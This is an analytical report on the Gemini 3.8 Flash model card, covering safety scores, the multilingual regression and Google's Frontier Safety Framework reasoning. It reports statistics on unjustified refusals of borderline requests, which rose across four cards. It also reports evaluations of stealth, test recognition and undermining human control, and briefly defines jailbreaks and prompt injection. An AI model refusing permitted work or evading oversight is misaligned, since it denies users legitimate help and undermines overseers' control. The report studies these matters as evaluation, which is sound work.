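# Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash Model Card (September 2026)

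## The model, its card and the terms Google uses

Gemini 3.8 Flash is an AI model that Google released on 2 September 2026. It takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. It is part of the Gemini 3 family and of Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. Google presents it mainly as a model for software engineering and for agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search or a code runner. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, released the model with a model card, which is a short published document on a model's make-up, intended uses, limitations and test results.

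### Release, price and access

Google released three Flash models in six weeks: Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. These dates come from its release notes for the Gemini API, the interface that outside software uses to call the models. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, which is why much of the new card consists of references to the 3.7 Flash card.

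3.8 Flash is a reasoning model, which means it produces intermediate working before it answers. Developers can set the amount of working to low, medium or high, according to Google's developer page for the model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). A higher setting can improve the answer on a hard task, but it takes longer and costs more.

The model processes and produces text in tokens, which are chunks often shorter than a word. According to the card, its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once, is up to 1 million tokens, and an answer can run to 64,000. These figures are rounded. Google Cloud's documentation for business customers, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, lists the exact limits as 1,048,576 and 65,536. A single prompt can hold about 45 minutes of video with sound, or roughly 8.4 hours of audio.

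Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, sets an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, the same as for 3.7 Flash. Both prices will later double, to $1.50 and $7.50, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026). The same increase takes effect for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027, according to a footnote in the previous model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). That card lists prices of $2 and $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and $2 and $12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so 3.8 Flash would still be cheaper per token than either after the increase.

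Google warns that 3.8 Flash may use more tokens than its predecessor on complex work, which could raise the cost per task, because it takes extra reasoning steps and calls its tools repeatedly. In the launch post, Google advised developers concerned about this to choose a lower setting or stay with 3.7 Flash, which it described as "fully supported". Five weeks later, on 8 October, Google deprecated 3.7 Flash and began routing requests for it to 3.8 Flash automatically, according to its release notes.

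In the card Google names six channels for the model:

- the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot;
- AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search;
- Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, both for developers;
- Google Antigravity, a tool for building software with agents;
- the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, for businesses.

The list in the 3.7 Flash card omits AI Mode and includes the Gemini app only as "Gemini App - Spark". Google therefore offered 3.8 Flash to a wider public than 3.7 Flash, at first through its paid AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions. It also released a related model with looser cybersecurity restrictions, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, but only to vetted defenders.

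Google soon replaced 3.8 Flash as its standard model. On 12 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a successor for agents and everyday tasks in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced 3.8 Flash in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, according to Financial Express' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaces 3.8 Flash for free*.

### What the card contains

Google opens each of its model cards by saying that the card provides "essential information" on a model, including its known limitations, the measures against misuse and its safety performance. The cards are summaries, and on its frontier safety page Google DeepMind directs readers to separate safety reports for the full evaluation results.

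The cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash have the same headings in the same order, but the amount of content under them differs. The table shows what Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) includes and what Google leaves to the card for 3.7 Flash.

| Part of the card | In the 3.8 Flash card | Left to the 3.7 Flash card |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | Short description, base model, inputs, outputs | Architecture |
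| Model data | Only the name of the base model | Training dataset, data processing |
| Implementation | Only the name of the base model | Hardware, software, sustainability |
| Distribution | Six channels, terms of service | Nothing |
| Evaluation | Benchmark areas and results, link to a page on methods | Nothing |
| Use and limitations | Intended uses, main limitations, knowledge cutoff | Acceptable usage, further limitations |
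| Content safety | Five scores relative to 3.7 Flash, summary of red teaming | Evaluation approach, safety policies |
| Frontier safety | A one-paragraph conclusion | Findings for each type of risk |

Google refers the reader to the 3.7 Flash card ten times in this short document. This hardly matters for hardware, since two models three weeks apart probably ran on much the same machines. It matters more for training, because Google's launch post credits the gains in coding and reasoning partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity", which the card doesn't describe. The card's section on acceptable usage also names the wrong model, referring to "the acceptable usage for Gemini 3.7 Flash". This is probably left over from copying and does no harm, but the reader has to assume that the same rules apply to 3.8 Flash.

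Google describes the model's limitations briefly. Like other models of its type, 3.8 Flash may hallucinate, or state false things as fact. It may sometimes be slow or time out. It may also use more tokens at higher effort settings, which is the only listed limitation absent from the 3.7 Flash card. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, Google DeepMind writes that it is "continually working" to improve resistance and has "recently strengthened" its frontier safety mitigations. The sentence gives no success rate for jailbreaks. It also appears word for word in the 3.7 Flash card, so "recently" is not evidence of a change made for 3.8 Flash.

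The model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, is March 2026. Google says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google does not name those domains, so users can't tell in advance whether the model has information about, for example, an event from autumn 2025.

The safety results come from two kinds of testing. Google ran automated tests and reports the results only as differences from 3.7 Flash, in percentage points (pp), where a move from 10% to 15% is 5 pp. Google also used red teaming, in which specialists from outside the group that developed the model tried to draw harmful or faulty behaviour out of it. They found safety performance similar to or better than that of 3.7 Flash, and the model met Google's launch thresholds for child safety. They also looked for problems beyond Google's formal policies,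 comparing the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model from the larger Pro line, and found "no egregious concerns". The card has no figures for the red teaming, including the number of testers, the number of attempts or the success rate.

Google reserves the right to update its model cards. When it revised the card for an older model, *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, it added a footnote explaining the change in naming. The 3.8 Flash card has no such note and is dated only "Published: September, 2026". No later revision is known, so this report covers the original version, as it appeared online on 3 September 2026.

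### The Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds

The last part of the card relies on terms from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, Google's set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Google published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, applies to both 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

Google sorts the risks into four domains. CBRN covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber covers help with cyber attacks. Harmful manipulation means the misuse of a model's persuasive abilities in ways that could cause large-scale harm. Machine-learning R&D and misalignment covers both the risk that a model could speed up AI research so much that society can't manage the consequences and the risk that a model could act against the intentions of the people in charge of it.

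Google defines at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL) in each domain, which is a level of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks that are significant but not severe. TCLs exist in only two of the four domains. Google uses "T/CCL" to refer to both levels.

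| Domain | TCL | CCL |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with added expected harm at severe scale (exploratory) |
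| Machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Automation: can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost |

The Framework doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount of money that separates "significant" harm from "severe" harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If Google judges that a model reaches no T/CCL, it treats the risk as acceptable for further development and release. If a model reaches one, Google must assess the risk that remains after mitigation. For a CCL, it must also write a safety case, which is a checkable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable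 level.

An alert threshold is a warning level that Google sets slightly below a CCL. Google tests a new frontier model against the T/CCLs in what it calls a critical capability assessment, or full assessment for short. A later version might cross a CCL before the next full assessment, so the alert threshold has to give early warning. When a model crosses it, Google must examine how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually means mitigations. Crossing the threshold does not mean that the model has the critical ability.

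The CBRN results for 3.7 Flash show how the three marks work. Google DeepMind reports that some of the experts who tested the model obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both harmful scenarios they tried. Google therefore judged that the model had reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL, but that it fell short of the CCL itself because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model towards certain details. Google also judged that the model had not reached the TCL.

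This last finding seems odd because the TCL marks a lower level of risk than the CCL, and the alert threshold lies just under the CCL, so one would expect a model to pass the TCL first. The card does not explain this order. A plausible explanation is that the thresholds are not all measured on the same scale. The T/CCLs are defined by the harm a model could help to cause, whereas Google may base an alert threshold on test scores, expert opinion or other information, and can set it cautiously. Whatever the reason, a model that has reached no T/CCL may still have reached an alert threshold, and 3.7 Flash had reached another one in the cyber domain.

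### The card's main conclusions

Google DeepMind concludes that 3.8 Flash performs much like 3.7 Flash overall on safety and tone, with a low rate of unjustified refusals (refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely). Its safety performance in languages other than English "regressed slightly", by 5.4 percentage points on the automated test. Google considers 3.8 Flash unlikely to reach any T/CCL, reasoning that 3.7 Flash reached none and that the new model shows no material increase in the relevant abilities.

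## Safety scores compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash

Four of the five automated scores for 3.8 Flash are close to those of 3.7 Flash. The fifth, on safety in multiple languages, is 5.4 percentage points worse.

| Test | What it measures | Change from 3.7 Flash | Better direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Breaches of Google's content policies in text answers to text | -0.4 pp | Lower | Marginally better |
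| Multilingual safety | Breaches of the policies across multiple languages | +5.4 pp | Lower | Worse |
| Image-to-text safety | Breaches of the policies in text answers to images | 0.0 pp | Lower | Unchanged |
| Tone | "Objective tone" of the model's responses | +0.2 pp | Higher | Marginally better |
| Unjustified refusals | Ability to answer borderline prompts while remaining safe | +1.1 pp | Lower | Worse |

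Google DeepMind describes each test in one line. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the policies behind the three safety tests prohibit six kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus.

The card presents the scores as changes in "performance", which is confusing for tests where a lower score is better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) is clearer because it states that an increase on the safety tests means a higher violation rate. If Google still scores the tests this way, the automated grader flagged about 54 more responses per 1,000 from 3.8 Flash than from 3.7 Flash on the multilingual test.

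Google does not define "objective tone". The 2.5 Flash card named a "preachy" manner as that model's main tone problem, so the test probably penalises moralising. The cards through 3.7 Flash said the test measured the tone of the model's refusals, but the 3.8 Flash card refers to its "responses". It's unclear whether Google widened the test or only reworded the description.

All five scores come from the development phase, and Google presents them as "some" of its internal safety results.

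### Base rates and sample sizes

A difference such as the +5.4 percentage points on the multilingual test doesn't show how often either model broke the policies. If 3.7 Flash did so in 1% of its responses, 3.8 Flash did so in 6.4%, more than six times as often. If 3.7 Flash's rate was 30%, 3.8 Flash's was 35.4%, an increase of less than a fifth.

A violation rate can't be below zero, so 3.8 Flash's rate on this test must be at least 5.4%. Rates in Google's tests are sometimes much higher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports that the model's image safety score is 21.7 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, so the older model must have broken the policies in at least 21.7% of its responses.

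Outside tests of other Gemini models don't narrow the range much, because the results depend heavily on the prompts and grading. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark where 1.00 is the best score, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on English prompts and 0.53 across four languages, the largest drop among the 14 models compared. In *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that process speech, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro gave unsafe responses at most 3.1% of the time. A rise of 5.4 points would nearly triple a violation rate of 3.1%, but would add little more than a tenth to the rate of about 47% that the four-language AIR-BENCH Live score suggests.

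Readers easily mistake percentage points for relative changes. The preview version of 2.5 Flash scored 4.1 points worse on text safety than its predecessor, and an AI-generated summary on the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reported this as "4.1% more unsafe text" (OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025)). Google encouraged this mistake by writing "%" in its older cards. It now writes "pp", which is clearer.

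The card also gives no sample sizes or error margins, although Google DeepMind writes that it expects variation in the automated results. How much this matters depends on the number of prompts. Suppose the true rates were 10% for 3.7 Flash and 15.4% for 3.8 Flash. With 200 prompts per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 points either way, so the rise could be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts per model, the margin would be about 2.1 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. These margins assume the two sets of responses are independent, and giving both models the same prompts would usually narrow them. At similar rates, even 2,000 prompts would be too few to distinguish changes of 0.4 or 1.1 points from noise.

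### The multilingual regression

The multilingual regression that Google DeepMind calls slight is almost five times as large as the next largest change in the table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported a multilingual improvement of similar size, 5.45 points, but described it quite differently, saying that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual safety.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) provides an outside comparison. It repeated an older test, MultiJail, on 13 recent models, using harmful prompts in ten languages. The original test had found models much less safe in low-resource languages (those with little training text), but the repeat found that this gap had largely closed for the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe rate was 2.8 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. (The paper also puts the gap within 1 point for every leading Google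 model, which doesn't fit that figure.) The comparison is rough because the prompts and grading differ from Google's, but 5.4 points is nearly twice the gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google doesn't name the languages it tested. An average over several languages can hide a large failure in one of them. If the test gave equal weight to ten languages, for example, a rise of 54 points in one and no change in the other nine would also produce +5.4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach that found uneven results of this kind. Translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the success rate of attacks on a widely used model from under 1% to 79%, while the rates for languages with more training data were much lower.

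Newer results are less dramatic. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It found no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. Rates in those five languages ranged only from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. But the paper also shows that figures for single languages can be unreliable. Its 24% rate on one set of Yoruba prompts is based on six responses that a program labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

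"Slightly" would be fair if the base rate was high and the rise was spread evenly, or if most of the additional flags were mistakes. The card doesn't include the figures needed to check either possibility. Google's launch post doesn't mention the regression. Its safety passage covers safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, and better resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

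### The same tests in four Flash cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the next three Flash cards have the same five rows, and each card compares its model with the previous one. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Test | 3.5 Flash vs 3 Flash | 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety (lower is better) | -3.9 | -1.35 | +1.17 | -0.4 |
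| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | -2.6 | -5.45 | -0.48 | +5.4 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +8.9 | -3.31 | -0.47 | +0.2 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 |

The last three changes in multilingual safety sum to -0.53. If changes from separate rows can be added, 3.8 Flash would be almost back at the level of 3.5 Flash, and the gain from July would have been gone by September.

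In each card, Google writes that it has improved its evaluations and warns that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. Adding the differences only works if each model keeps the same score from one card to the next. Suppose 3.7 Flash had a violation rate of 4% on the August version of the multilingual test, and Google then added harder prompts that raised the same model's rate to 9%. The August comparison would end at 4% and the September comparison would start at 9%, so the sum would leave out 5 points. The totals are therefore only illustrative. The warning has the same wording in all four cards, so a reader can't tell whether Google changed the tests in the three weeks between 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

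The direction of each change is safer to use than the total, since Google presumably ran both models in a pair on the same version of the test. Unjustified refusals rose in all four cards, and Google called them low each time. The cards publish only changes, not levels, so they don't show whether refusals are low, but the description may well be accurate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which comes just before these four, reports that unjustified refusals fell 10.4 points compared with 2.5 Flash, and the four later rises add up to about 3 points. Four rises in a row are weak evidence of a trend, since they would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each change were as likely to be a rise as a fall.

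A model that answers more borderline requests tends to break safety rules more often. This may have happened with 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind reported that its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones had wrongly refused, and the violation rate rose by 8.7 points on text and 12.9 on images. With 3.8 Flash, multilingual safety and unjustified refusals both got worse, so greater willingness to answer doesn't obviously explain the drop in multilingual safety. It still could if the refusal test is mostly in English, but Google doesn't give the language of that test either.

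The column heading compares 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, but the footnote to the tone row gives Gemini 3 Flash as the baseline. A tone score of +0.2 means that tone barely changed if the baseline is 3.7 Flash, but it would mean that the 8.9-point gain of 3.5 Flash had almost disappeared if the baseline is 3 Flash. The heading is probably right and the footnote left over from an older card. The same footnote appears in the 3.5 Flash card, where 3 Flash was the correct baseline. The 3.6 Flash card also gave the correct baseline, but the old footnote returned in the 3.7 Flash card. The footnote also mentions a test of instruction following, which is missing from the tables in all four cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* compares that model with Gemini 3 Pro in the corresponding table.

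### Manual review and red teaming

Google DeepMind says its staff manually reviewed the flagged content behind the worse scores and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives (acceptable responses the grader flagged by mistake) or "not egregious". It doesn't give the number of responses reviewed or the share in each group, and the violations it calls "not egregious" are still violations.

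False positives could account for the +5.4 only if 3.8 Flash received more of them than 3.7 Flash did. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of all responses, it does so for both models, and the errors cancel out when Google subtracts one score from the other. 3.8 Flash could receive more false flags if, for example, it writes longer answers in some languages, but the card contains no such explanation. The sentence about the review is also in the 3.7 Flash card, where the multilingual score had improved, so Google didn't write it in response to this result. The 2.5 Flash card described the violations, which were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. The 3.8 Flash card has no such description.

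A review of flagged responses also can't find the violations that the grader missed. This matters most outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study of 28 languages in which models used as graders had difficulty recognising harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. Developers can measure the problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an exercise in ten languages in which the organisers counted how often human annotators disagreed with an AI grader's verdicts. With a disagreement rate for the multilingual test, readers could tell how much of the +5.4 to discount.

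The human red teaming results look more reassuring, with safety similar to or better than that of 3.7 Flash and no egregious concerns. These findings are compatible with the multilingual result. Red teamers look for serious failures, while the automated test counts every breach, however minor. The card doesn't list the languages the red teamers used, so they may have worked mainly in English. A team testing a few hundred prompts by hand could also easily miss a change of 5 points.

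Google DeepMind reported a similar verdict for 2.5 Flash, whose automated scores had worsened more, with increases of 8.7 and 12.9 points. It said evaluators from outside the development team found the model's safety "similar" to that of its predecessor. A verdict of "similar" therefore doesn't rule out a rise of 5.4 points in one area. The red teaming is some evidence against a serious new failure, but the automated score is more relevant to someone who uses 3.8 Flash in a language other than English.

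## The frontier safety conclusion and the argument behind it

Google's conclusion about severe risks from 3.8 Flash rests mainly on its tests of the previous model. The argument in the card has three steps:

1. Google fully assessed 3.7 Flash under the FSF and found that it reached no T/CCL.
2. Compared with 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the Framework's risk domains.
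3. 3.8 Flash is therefore unlikely to reach any T/CCL.

This reasoning works if the new model's gains are smaller than the gap between 3.7 Flash and each level. Google DeepMind writes that it is "confident" in the conclusion, but the card has no figures for the gains or the gap.

The conclusion affects what Google has to do before release. If a model reaches the CBRN or cyber CCL, Google's internal governance body must review the safety case and accept the remaining risk before a general release. Google also recommends protecting such a model from theft at Security Level 2+, which covers insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists this security standard and the new TCLs as the two main changes in version 3.1. The Framework requires none of these steps for a model that reaches no T/CCL.

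### The rule for later versions

Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needs another one only if it meets two conditions:

- it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance;
- Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

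Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". Google built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, so the rule for later versions presumably applies to it.

Google checks the first condition with a material capability change assessment, usually after post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's skills and behaviour. The assessment compares the new version with the last one Google fully assessed, using the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. For the second condition, Google "may also" run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous abilities. Because these tests are optional, the rule lets Google release an updated model without testing it again for dangerous abilities.

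The rule's choice of baseline is a strength, because if Google compared each version only with the one before, small gains could add up to a large one without ever triggering a full assessment. For 3.8 Flash, the two baselines are the same because Google had fully assessed its immediate predecessor.

The meaning of "material" is less clear. In the rule, a material increase in performance and its effect on risk are separate conditions. The Framework's glossary combines them, defining a material capability increase as one that could undermine Google's case for accepting the risk, for example because the new version reaches a CCL that the old one did not. If the card uses the glossary's definition, step 2 of the argument means little more than that Google doesn't think the model has crossed a CCL, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

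The card also limits the claim to the Framework's domains, whereas the rule refers to performance in general. A large improvement in legal work, for example, would not contradict the claim.

### What Google found in 3.7 Flash

The 3.7 Flash card supports the first step of the argument. Google DeepMind reports these results:

| Level | Alert threshold | T/CCL |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN TCL | Does not apply | Not reached |
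| CBRN CCL | Reached | Not reached |
| Cyber CCL | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation CCL | Not reached | Not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Does not apply | Not reached |
| Machine-learning R&D CCLs (acceleration and automation) | Not reached | Not reached |

On CBRN, Google rules out both levels with "reasonable confidence". Experts who used the model did modestly better than people would with web sources alone. In ruling out the TCL, Google writes that the model lacked the practical depth needed to complete the harmful scenarios it treats as priorities. But some experts succeeded at every stage of two scenarios, which put the model at the alert threshold for the CCL. These two statements are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if only a few experts succeeded or if the TCL tests used other scenarios, but the card doesn't explain.

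The cyber finding is the shortest, though it matters most for judging 3.8 Flash, which was trained in cybersecurity. Google writes only that 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that the company continues to deploy mitigations. The card doesn't name the tests or give any scores.

In studies with human participants, 3.7 Flash had some ability to influence people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to reach the alert threshold for manipulation. Google cautions that its tests may not bring out the model's full ability, and that attackers could make large-scale use of a model without safeguards.

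3.7 Flash performed much like Gemini 3.1 Pro on stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. It did better than 3.1 Pro on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. It could recognise a test environment but could not bypass the restrictions there. That recognition makes the results somewhat harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could behave differently outside one, though the card contains no evidence that 3.7 Flash did so.

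In machine-learning R&D, the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help.

The card covers each of these findings in a few sentences and links to the longer Gemini 3.7 Frontier Safety Framework Report. Two days after releasing the model, Google DeepMind still described this report as due "shortly", but the card linked to it by 3 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the same kind of report for an earlier model. The 3.8 Flash card doesn't link to a report of its own and instead refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card.

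### How much 3.8 Flash improved

The benchmark results Google published for 3.8 Flash at launch give outside readers some way to test step 2. Zeeb (2026) reproduces many of them in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, a post for the software company Vellum. The table combines them with the figures for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash from the 3.7 Flash card.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | Latest gain | Previous gain |
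|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 48.6% | 65.3% | 73.7% | +8.4 pp | +16.7 pp |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding through a command line | 78.0% | 85.8% | 89.4% | +3.6 pp | +7.8 pp |
| HLE-Verified | Expert questions in many subjects | 51.2% | 53.6% | 54.9% | +1.3 pp | +2.4 pp |
| LABBench2 | Biology research tasks | 76.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% | +4.1 pp | +6.0 pp |
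| BioMysteryBench, solvable by humans | Bioinformatics research | 80.6% | 87.1% | 88.8% | +1.7 pp | +6.5 pp |
| BioMysteryBench, difficult for humans | Bioinformatics research | 41.2% | 43.5% | 56.5% | +13.0 pp | +2.3 pp |

In five of the six rows, 3.8 Flash gained less over 3.7 Flash than 3.7 Flash had gained over 3.6 Flash. On the two coding tests, it gained about half as much. These smaller gains fit Google's decision to assess 3.7 Flash in full but not 3.8 Flash, although Google doesn't say that benchmark scores were the reason.

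The exception is the difficult part of BioMysteryBench, where the score rose by 13 points. The rise may be partly luck. All seven models with published scores on this part have scores that fit multiples of 1/85, which suggests that Google counted 85 answers per model. In that case, 3.8 Flash gave 11 more correct answers than 3.7 Flash, and the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points if the answers were independent.

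Figures from different tables also may not be directly comparable. Google reports a score for 3.7 Flash on OSWorld-2.0, a test of computer use, of 47.9% in the August card and 50.6% in the September results. The 3.7 Flash scores on DeepSWE, HLE-Verified and the difficult part of BioMysteryBench are the same in both.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model would help someone cause harm. A model can get better at analysing biological data without giving more help with a weapon. Still, Google judged 3.7 Flash to be below the CBRN levels partly because the model lacked expert knowledge and needed experts to steer it, and gains on difficult biology tasks could reduce both limitations. A new result from the CBRN tests would be much better evidence than these benchmarks.

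Google doesn't seem to regard large benchmark gains as material in themselves. In July, Google DeepMind judged that 3.6 Flash showed no material increase over the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Framework's domains. Yet 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE against 12% for 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, which is close to one of the Framework's domains.

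Google's description of the training is harder to reconcile with step 2. Its launch post credits the gains partly to cybersecurity training, yet the card reports no material increase in any Framework domain, including cyber. Training in a field usually improves performance in that field, though both statements could be true if the security exercises mostly taught general skills such as reading code carefully. Comparing cyber scores for 3.8 Flash and 3.7 Flash would be the obvious check, but the cyber results that Zeeb reproduces include no score for the general 3.8 Flash.

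The launch post attributes the performance gains to the model's extra reasoning steps and tool calls, which also counts in Google's favour. Zeeb cites an estimate of roughly 30% more output tokens per task. Google's early warning evaluations are supposed to give a model suitable tools and plenty of computing power to show what a determined user could get out of it. If Google tested 3.7 Flash that way, the August assessment may already have captured some of the ability that 3.8 Flash now shows by default.

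In the launch post, Google writes that "long-running agentic loops" evaluated and refined the underlying models and further accelerated both releases. The machine-learning R&D acceleration CCL concerns this kind of use, and the Framework allows Google to assess that CCL from its own rate of progress. One sentence in a launch post is weak evidence that AI progress has sped up substantially. Google doesn't specify how much time the loops saved, and the card doesn't discuss them. On Terminal-bench 4.0, a test of long general tasks for agents, 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%, against 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That suggests 3.8 Flash still can't work independently for long.

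### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google released the security variant, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, on the same day. It is for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Google gives access only through its new Fairwind Program. According to Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant*, governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms can apply. Google promises to vet every applicant for a record of ethical operations. Zeeb names Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake, Wiz and Armadin as early participants. The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026) points out that Google does not disclose which governments have access.

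The variant's best-known result is on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can find vulnerabilities in software written in C and C++. Zeeb lists these scores from Google's chart:

| Model | Developer | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Google | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | OpenAI | 85.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | 77.5% |

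Such scores depend partly on the software around the model. Google DeepMind (2026) tested the previous variant, 3.5 Flash Cyber, using its security agent CodeMender, which could call the model up to five times to produce one report.

The Next Web describes all of Google's security claims as internal. That is fair for two prominent ones: the discovery of a critical vulnerability in under two hours, and 2.6 times more correct patches for the Chrome browser than the best commercial models produced. But an outside company, Collinear, ran the CWE-Bench patching test, on which 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 47.2%, just behind a leading model at 47.8%.

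These results don't directly measure the general 3.8 Flash. For example, on Google's internal test of finding vulnerabilities in 20 programming languages, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded on 71.0% of tasks and 3.7 Flash on 58.9%. The gap of about 12 points could come from improvements that the general 3.8 Flash shares, from extra security training that only the Cyber variant received, or from that variant's looser safeguards. Readers can't separate these causes without a score for the general 3.8 Flash.

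The causes matter because Google defines a CCL by what a model could do without mitigations. Google says the two models share the same "foundational intelligence" and that the variant has more permissive cyber safeguards. If safeguards were the only difference, the variant's scores would be a good guide to the general model's underlying ability. But The Next Web and Zeeb both describe the variant as tuned for security work, which would make its scores a worse guide. General models can also catch up quickly with specialised ones. On the same internal test, 3.7 Flash beat the specialised 3.5 Flash Cyber, which scored 46.6%.

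Even a very high CyberGym score wouldn't show that a model had reached the cyber CCL, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. To reach the CCL, a model must help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. Google says it prioritised fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them when it developed the variant.

The 3.8 Flash card doesn't mention the Cyber variant, so the card's frontier safety conclusion doesn't automatically cover that variant. The Framework allows Google to skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if Google's governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google doesn't say in the launch post or the card whether it used this exception.

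### The alert thresholds and the missing cyber test

The biggest weakness in Google's argument is that 3.7 Flash had reached the two alert thresholds. Reaching one means that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The thresholds are meant for cases like 3.8 Flash, a more capable version that Google released without its own full assessment.

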